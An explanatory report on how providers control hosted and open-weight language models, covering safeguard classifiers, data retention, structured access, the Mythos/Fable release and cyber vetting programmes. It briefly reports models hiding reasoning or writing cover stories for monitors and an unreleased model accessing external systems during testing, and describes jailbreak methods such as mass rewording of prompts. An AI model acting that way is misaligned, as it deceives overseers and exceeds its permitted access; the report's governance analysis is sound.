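# Chat and API Access to Large Language Models: Control, Monitoring and Who Benefits

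## Chat, API and downloadable weights: what each lets a provider control

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most users never have a copy. They use a chat interface, which is a website or app such as ChatGPT or Claude, or software that sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Both are forms of hosted access, meaning that the model stays on servers that another organisation runs or rents. That organisation, the provider, runs the model and sets the terms of use. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

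Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can turn customers away, monitor what they do, change the rules, set a price and withdraw the service. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of these powers on release. Many users reach the provider's model through a cloud company or an application maker, which holds some of these powers itself.

### What happens to a request

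When a person asks a model to summarise a contract, the request carries the person's login or, if a program sent it, an API key, which is a secret string that identifies a customer. The server looks up the account and refuses the request if the provider has closed the account or the customer has passed a rate limit, a cap on use in a given time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) document for their services, and found account identification and rate limits at all four. However, an account does not prove who somebody is. Anthropic's privacy policy, for instance, provides for identity documents and biometric data only in defined circumstances. Under vetted access, a provider or a government also checks a user's identity and purpose before opening a capability.

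The server then adds other text to the user's words before the model processes them. This usually includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words. The provider writes the system prompt in a chat app, while developers who use the API write their own. Anthropic uses the system prompt in its apps to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. It revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and in a customer's program. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

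*Flama* (2026), a paper on a Python framework for serving models, describes the next stage, running the model. One layer of software parses the request into messages. Another converts the messages into numbered tokens, which are often parts of words, and passes them to the inference engine, the program that runs the model on the hardware. The engine returns text in small increments, with a running count of tokens and, at the end, the reason it stopped. A decoder separates the answer from any reasoning and any requests to use a tool, such as a search engine, and the server streams the result to the user.

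A safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs, can act at several points. OpenAI sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk. If it suspects that a user is breaking its policies, it may hold back the stream while it runs further checks, and if the request fails them the user receives no text. Most safeguard classifiers read text, but some, called activation probes, read the numbers inside the model as it runs. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a system for running such probes, treats the two as complementary because text filters work with any model, including one reached only through an API, but read only text and check streamed output in chunks, while a probe can act at each token. Since a probe needs access to the running model, an outside firm that builds on an API can add its own text filter but cannot use probes unless the provider offers them.

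The provider can log requests and responses. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Some customers get approval for zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store their requests and outputs, with some exceptions. For example, if OpenAI's scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's setting.

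A provider can give up some of its logging and still block requests. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models because, it said, some attacks only show up across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one technique in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards. After objections from regulated industries, Anthropic offered eligible businesses a temporary return to zero data retention, but real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic, including theirs, according to its *Covered Models*. Under the planned replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can hold the log in its own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems analyse it, and any warnings go to the customer's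 staff.

Finally, chat users typically pay a monthly subscription or nothing, while API customers pay by the token. In September 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At those prices, summarizing a 20,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens would cost 20 cents for the input and 5 cents for the output. The token count used for billing is also a record of use. Ansari found that all four vendors meter each request and separately count the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers.

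### Five routes to the same model

A request goes through roughly these stages on every hosted route, but the provider does not always run all of them. For downloaded weights, the answers below are about the developer that published them.

| Route | Can it identify the end user? | Can it see the content? | Can it change the model? | Can it revoke access? | Can it charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
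| Provider's own chat app | Yes, as an account holder | Yes | Yes, along with the system prompt | Yes, account by account | Yes, usually by subscription |
| Provider's own API | It knows the customer | Yes by default; it stores less under zero data retention | Yes; it can also retire old versions | Yes, for the whole organisation or part of it | Yes, by the token |
| API resold by a cloud company | Often not; the cloud company may hold the account | Depends on the cloud and the model | Yes, by supplying a new version | Yes, if necessary through the cloud company | Yes, through the cloud company's bill |
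| Application built by another firm | Only by a code, if the builder sends one | Yes, whatever the application sends | Yes; the builder picks from the versions on offer | Yes, for one coded user or the whole application | It charges the builder, who sets the user's price |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | No; it can only publish a new version | No | Not by metering, only under licence terms |

The cloud row covers the most varied arrangements. AWS resells other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS says that in the standard arrangement, it copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and the developer can't see the logs or customers' prompts. Many firms chose Bedrock for this reason and were unhappy when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026 on different terms. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*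 (2026) reported that customers had to let their prompts and outputs leave AWS for Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. One German user called the condition a "deal breaker".

The terms have since changed. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps Fable traffic in its own systems for up to 30 days, where its staff may review it, and shares none of it with Anthropic. Only a few months earlier, both companies could read traffic for the same model on the same service.

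On Azure, Microsoft runs the OpenAI models that it sells directly, and its own personnel analyse prompts and outputs for abuse. For Claude, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages and processes the prompts, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. A buyer therefore cannot tell who will hold the data just from knowing that a model is on Azure or AWS.

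A provider can cut off access even if it does not see the content. Three days after Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw it from all users, citing a US export-control directive, and AWS passed the order on to its customers. (Anthropic's list of covered models now shows Fable 5 as generally available, including on Bedrock.) AWS may also suspend a customer who breaks the terms or fails to answer questions about possible violations, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A customer on this route therefore depends on both the model provider and the cloud company for continued service.

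When another firm builds an application on the API, the provider may not be able to tell the application's users apart, because all their requests arrive under the builder's key. A law firm's contract tool, for example, looks to the provider like one customer, whether ten people use it or ten thousand. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that builders attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a code computed from the user's name or email address, which stays the same for that user without disclosing who it is. The identifiers let OpenAI block individual users. Without them, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the builder's whole organisation if its systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity. Even with them, it relies on the builder to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

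These chains can be hard for users to see. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by default uses OpenAI models on servers that Microsoft operates. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, reported that from July 24, 2026, requests from eligible business customers could also go to servers that OpenAI operates. Administrators can turn this off, but the firm could not tell how the list of models would show users which ones run on Microsoft's servers and which on OpenAI's.

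When someone downloads a model's weights and runs them on a personal computer, there is, as Ansari puts it, no shared monitoring substrate, and only the user can log, meter or stop the model's use. Users who retrain the model can also remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it. Anyone with a suitable machine can also offer an open-weight model through an API, using software such as Flama. Whoever runs that server can then monitor use and refuse requests. AWS, for instance, retains flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but not for the two general-purpose open-weight OpenAI models it hosts. A user who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another host or buy hardware to run the model.

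### Structured access

The theory behind these arrangements comes largely from Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford. His paper *Structured Access* (2022) introduced that term for controlled, arm's-length use of a model that the user cannot freely copy or alter. He compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order. They keep the printing technology to themselves and screen each order, because the same machine can make material for research or for a weapon.

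Structured access needs two kinds of controls. The first kind, use controls, governs who may use the system, for what, and with which functions. A developer can build use controls into the software, for example by leaving certain text out of the training data or filtering the model's outputs. It can also build them into the procedure for getting access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Vetting would leave the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else. Google limits the face recognition in its Vision API to a particular set of celebrities and restricts which customers may use it.

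Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building another version of it. Use controls achieve little without them, because even if a developer carefully trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, a user who can download the weights can retrain it until it complies. Keeping the weights on a server prevents this retraining. A user can still collect the model's answers and train a new model on them (distillation), and Shevlane suggests quotas on queries as one check on this. A provider can also allow some modification by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) and vetting the changes they propose.

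A file of model weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On the right computer, it is also a tool that can draft an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Publishing the file shares both the information and the tool. Through a hosted service, a provider can let people use the tool within set limits without giving them the weights.

Before providers had such services, a cautious developer's main option was selective disclosure, which means publishing some of the information and withholding the rest. Shevlane accepts that this works for plain facts. For example, a government can reveal how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret. He thinks it fails for "how to" knowledge with both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for either.

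In 2019, Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Because of this, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. The model didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot, including its offensive replies. At best, the omission restricted the chatbot to persistent users, who are not necessarily responsible ones.

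Publishing information also weakens a developer's control because the developer cannot take it back and recipients can pass it on. Being unable to take it back is a serious drawback because a technology's harms often become clear only after it has spread, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Shevlane argues in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that a developer who still holds the model can respond to such harms by restricting what the model does or withdrawing it.

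Software that runs on the user's own machine can have some of these protections too. Researchers have designed models that stop working properly if anyone changes their weights, and others that perform well only with a secret key. Shevlane thinks such protection is hard to achieve because the developer cannot watch what happens on somebody else's computer, and he considers the cloud better suited to structured access. He answers the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access.

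His case for the cloud is strong for controlling the model but weaker for controlling its outputs. Once a user has a working recipe for something dangerous, the provider can close the account but cannot take back the recipe. Hosted access lets the provider decide whether to answer each request, so the protection depends on how good those decisions are.

Ansari's survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use gives a rough idea of how well these controls work. Fifteen of the twenty already rely on technology that a major vendor runs commercially. Ansari rated thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user of middling capability, and three against one with the resources of an intelligence service. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because almost all of them depend on the cooperation of whoever operates the server. These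 ratings are one researcher's judgements, based mainly on vendors' documents and published research rather than attacks on live systems. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Still, it is unsurprising that the controls that come with hosted access restrain casual misusers much better than skilled ones and do not restrain the operator.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI tried selective disclosure before it tried structured access. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the trained model out of concern about malicious uses and releasing a much smaller one instead. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, leaving time between them to study risks and benefits, and published the largest in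 November 2019.

Shevlane does not count this as structured access, for two reasons. First, model size is a crude control. OpenAI expected the small models to write less convincing fake news, and they probably did, but they were also worse at nearly everything else, so the limit affected harmless users as much as harmful ones. Second, OpenAI placed no controls on modification, so anyone who downloaded a version could retrain it as they liked. OpenAI controlled only which files to publish and when. This allowed time for research, which was valuable in itself, but OpenAI could not undo a release.

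GPT-3 followed in 2020, and this time OpenAI kept the weights private. In June it began giving approved users access to the model through an API and a web interface. It restricted access partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried that people could use a freely available model to mass-produce disinformation. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam and targeted political advertising. It judged other uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Firms needed OpenAI's approval to build GPT-3 into a product.

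OpenAI did not want outside developers to build open-ended chatbots, but its rules favoured narrow products, so a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably be allowed. A developer could make one without changing the model, by putting a few examples before each user's question in which the chatbot answered questions about triangles and integers but declined one about a presidential election. OpenAI could monitor the prompts sent through the API, so it could in principle notice if the developer later dropped the restriction.

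In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, to anyone who registered. The model had also changed. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-3 as a text engine whose users had to supply examples and formatting. Further training on human feedback produced models that followed plain instructions, so people could use them without knowing prompt design. But a general chatbot has no single purpose that a provider could approve in advance, so OpenAI had to rely much more on controls that work during use: accounts, classifiers and logs.

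The product has also become harder to separate from the model. As Afridi and colleagues recount, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them according to the conversation. Changing the router can change the answers users get, even if the weights of both models stay the same.

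## Choosing how widely to release a model and which functions to expose

A newly trained model sits on its developer's servers, where nobody outside the company can use it. The developer decides who may use it and which functions they get. It can make these choices separately. For example, it can give a few partner companies every function and the public the same model with some functions switched off.

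### From research staff to open weights

| Who can use the model | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Few users to watch, and time for tests before anyone depends on the model | Few perspectives, no revenue, and a risk of accidents during tests | Yes |
| All staff | The company sees how the model behaves in everyday work | The model reaches more company systems, and outsiders still cannot check it | Yes, but code it has written may stay in use |
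| Named partners | The developer can choose those with the most to protect and set security conditions | The developer may overlook useful strangers | Yes |
| Vetted users | Anyone with a suitable identity and purpose can apply | Checks take time, collect personal data and sometimes fail | Yes |
| Anyone, through an API | Firms and researchers can build on the model | Users can automate misuse or collect outputs for distillation | Yes, but customers' products may stop working |
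| Anyone, through a chat app | People need no programming skill | Misusers need none either, and the provider has more accounts to monitor | Yes, but people lose a service they may rely on |
| Anyone, through open weights | Users can study, alter and keep the model, and their data stays with them | Nobody can monitor private copies, and users can remove safeguards | No |

A developer that is unsure about a risk has good reason to start with the more restricted options near the top of this table. It can widen hosted access later and narrow it again by closing accounts, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

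*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. DeepMind's language model Gopher was fully closed, so only DeepMind could study it. BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers built, was fully open, which in this scheme means that people can get components such as the training data as well as the model.

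After OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, developers increasingly closed or limited access to their language models. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Solaiman thinks the greater risk of powerful models may explain this, but also points to how many large companies could build such models and keep them closed.

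A limited release can become wider than the developer intended. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service launched. Solaiman also considers restricting downloads to approved researchers unreliable, since any of them can pass the file to a colleague.

Solaiman ranks API access as more open than a simple hosted interface because API customers can do more with the model. However, a chat app may well reach more people. A provider therefore has to consider both how many people it admits and how much each of them can do.

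The broadest argument for openness is about power. Solaiman warns that closed development leaves a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, to decide how systems behave everywhere. Shevlane doubts that publishing a model solves this. People who download it can use it as they like but have no say over how others use it, and organisations that are already powerful may gain the most. For instance, an employee with a copy of workplace surveillance software still cannot use it to monitor their employer. Open weights let users avoid a provider's rules, which matters a great deal to people the provider has refused, but they do not give the public a role in writing those rules.

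### What makes a released model usable

People with permission to use a model still need the money and skill to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides what users need into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and running costs. Technical usability covers the interface, the API, the licence and the skill a user needs. Utility covers what users can get out of the system, such as the languages it handles and the length of text it accepts.

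In a comparison of two open-weight and two closed models as of early 2025, running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Other companies sold API access to the same model for $5 per million input tokens, so $200,000 would have bought 40 billion input tokens. For most users, the practical way to use the model was through someone else's server. Smaller models can run on a personal computer.

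Solaiman and colleagues point out that a chat window also makes a model easier to use for people without technical training, including malicious ones, whether or not its weights are open. As the number of users grows, the provider needs more staff and computing power to spot misuse, while competitors push it to release faster and with fewer barriers.

### Functions a provider can grant or withhold

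Fine-tuning could help a hospital get discharge letters in its usual format, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Solaiman and colleagues cite research showing that this happens with closed models too, even when the customer means no harm. Ansari notes that controls outside the model can keep working after fine-tuning, so a provider that offers fine-tuning should not rely on the model's refusals.

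**Token probabilities** are the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token. If the API returns them, a firm using a model to sort emails into complaints and other messages can accept a label with a 98% probability and send one at 55% to a member of staff. Someone trying to copy the model can also learn more from these probabilities than from its text alone. Even limited API access can reveal details a provider has not published. Solaiman reports that EleutherAI's testing software made it possible to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

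**Visible reasoning** is the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. Users can read it to find where a calculation went wrong, and monitors can check it for signs of misconduct. It also creates a risk of copying through distillation, because another model can learn from it how to reach an answer. A provider can reduce this risk by showing customers only a summary while still monitoring the full text.

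However, reasoning text may not be an honest record. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, reported that the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for monitors.

**Tools** let a model search the web, run code or operate other software. Ansari argues that a modest model can become a powerful agent when a developer gives it tools and a lasting memory, so tests of the model alone can understate what it can do. When Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model protein-design software, for example, the model chose binding sites and ran the software without human help, and it matched or beat skilled human operators. The ability to carry out a long series of steps is also useful in a cyberattack. A provider can easily withhold tools in its own chat app, but API customers can write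 programs that connect the model to their own tools.

**Long context** means a model can take in a lot of text at once. The four models that Solaiman and colleagues compared accepted 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, enough for six to ten contracts of 20,000 tokens each. A lawyer could ask about conflicts between the contracts instead of summarising them one at a time. Long inputs cost more to process, and attackers can use the extra room to jailbreak a model, or get around its safeguards.

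**Fallback** sends a sensitive request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less damage than it would if the request were refused. But harmless questions that look dangerous get worse answers. Users also need to know when fallback happens, or they will blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes.

Safety researchers may need deeper access than ordinary customers. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the provider a program for analysing the model's internal workings. The provider would run it and return the results without handing over the weights.

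### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

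Anthropic said it restricted the model because attackers could use it to do serious damage and defenders needed time to fix their software before similar models became common. It gave access to 11 launch partners: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; Apple; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

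On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

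By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The restriction could therefore only delay wider access to such capabilities, and its value depended on how much software the partners repaired in the meantime.

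In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. One week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had restricted the first model of this class less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

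Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice when this happens. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate programme to give selected biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

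Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but that figure is an average across all users. A biologist would often get the older model, because Anthropic set the classifiers to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry, while a novelist may never trigger them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. Fable 5 still kept its advantage for general work. *Behold Mythos!* reported that it led an independent capability index by four points, even with fallback switched on.

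The evidence that the safeguards worked came mostly from Anthropic. Participants in a public contest with rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. An outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic called the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break in its technical report on the model.

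Anthropic has kept this division between a public model and a restricted one, apart from an interruption in June under a US government directive. It still sends many flagged cybersecurity and biology questions to less capable models, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, and teams whose legitimate work is hindered by this can apply for adjusted safeguards. In October 2026 it began moving Glasswing members into a larger verification programme with three levels of access.

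Anthropic used a different mix of controls for Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training, and the model falls back less often than Fable 5. Limiting what a model learns can reduce the need to police its use, but it also leaves vetted defenders with a less capable model.

### Did the capability justify the restriction?

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated its model's dangers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the announcement to OpenAI's decision to publicise the dangers of GPT-2 while withholding it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) argues that a provider can profit from reserving its best model for selected partners, so Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, although it scored about as well as Mythos on several cybersecurity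 tests.

The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence two days after the release of Fable 5. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the vulnerability), both of which an attacker needs to do.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index for exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both came close to the maximum score on older tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one, Mythos Preview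 succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, both of which save human reviewers time.

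Epoch AI expected that if models able to find and exploit software flaws became widely available, software makers would have to patch flaws much faster or face many more successful attacks. This supports a temporary restriction, especially on writing exploits. The case is weaker for restricting help with finding flaws, which defenders could already get from other models. A provider may struggle to block one while allowing the other, because a working exploit is also the best proof that a suspected flaw is real.

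### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that doesn't release a model still has to decide which of its staff, systems and automated agents may use it, because the model can affect outsiders even before release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success at tasks.

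OpenAI had also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, confirmed this. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI chose to prepare the model for release with stronger safeguards rather than keep it internal. It too places fewer restrictions on vetted defenders, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

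In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages: research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment to customers. A model must pass one review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains the model in an isolated environment without live internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order. Before and during internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by large numbers of customers.

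These reviews depend on the quality of the evidence behind them. OpenAI wants developers to prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes them as an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

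Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the companies should only use their strongest models internally. Mills reported on November 24 that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

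Internal-only use would keep a dangerous model away from criminals and make distillation much harder. The public could still benefit from some of the results, such as published mathematical proofs. Companies could also build products for science or business around a model without offering general access to it.

But the employees' main worry was that the models were hard to control even in internal tests, and withholding them from customers does not solve that. It also prevents outside researchers from checking the company's claims unless the company invites them in. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

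## Deciding who qualifies for restricted capabilities

A provider that reserves a capability for vetted users has to decide whom to trust before it sees how they use it. The most developed schemes are in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask models for much the same things. OpenAI runs one called Daybreak, which grew out of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program. Approved customers in both get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work.

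### From application to withdrawal

A company that wants Daybreak first fills out a form about its security work. Persona, an identity-checking firm, then emails the company's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks on eligibility and suitability and tells the company which tier it qualifies for, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key before they can begin the identity check.

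An applicant's purpose is harder to prove than their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the evidence the company wants from penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

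The provider then assigns a tier. These were the options in early December 2026:

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not the newest |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research | Business and enterprise customers | The newest cybersecurity model needs a further approval |
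| Anthropic Defense Access | Much the same as Blue | Individuals and organisations | An individual's approval covers only that person |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |

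Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one.

Approval then has to be limited to particular people and systems. Suppose a bank's public chatbot and security team share an OpenAI account. If approval covered the whole account, the chatbot's users would get the relaxed safeguards too. Daybreak is therefore off by default, and the bank's administrator turns it on for a specific API project or group of staff. OpenAI also requires single sign-on for Red and, by default, accepts API requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key alone would not be enough. For Defense Access, Anthropic accepts only API keys that expire within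 seven days, and it will stop accepting keys altogether on December 15.

Renewing access mostly means continuing to meet the conditions, which can change. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to get a hardware key. Someone who later removes the key can lose access, and to regain it they have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it turns down can reapply after seven days.

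### What an identity check proves

An identity check connects an account to a person or company that the provider can hold responsible. It helps the provider recognise a banned user who returns with a new email address, and it gives investigators a name to start from. This probably deters some misuse, at least by people who would use their own documents.

Verifying a user's identity does not prove their intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who plans to fix them or from someone preparing an attack. A passport does not show which of these the user is. Professional certificates show skill, which attackers may also have. A client's contract is better evidence because it shows permission for a particular test, but it reveals little about what the tester will do later.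 Someone else can also take over an honest user's account, which is why hardware keys are used.

Vetting leaves intent uncertain, so providers want to monitor what approved users do, which creates a problem for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) warned that these customers might face limits on its more permissive models, particularly on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers looked at only one request at a time.

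OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described a way around this in August. Under Private Safety Processing, requests are stored where OpenAI's staff cannot read them. Automated systems look for patterns across these requests and send OpenAI only a limited warning. API projects with zero data retention now generally need this system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

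OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Fortune (2026). OpenAI had added automated monitors for suspicious activity and expected them to catch some legitimate work. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

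At this stage the scheme was partly a remedy for false alarms, since users who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of the safeguards could regain it by joining. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company wanted very few users to need to join and planned to move from checking whole accounts to checking single requests in most cases.

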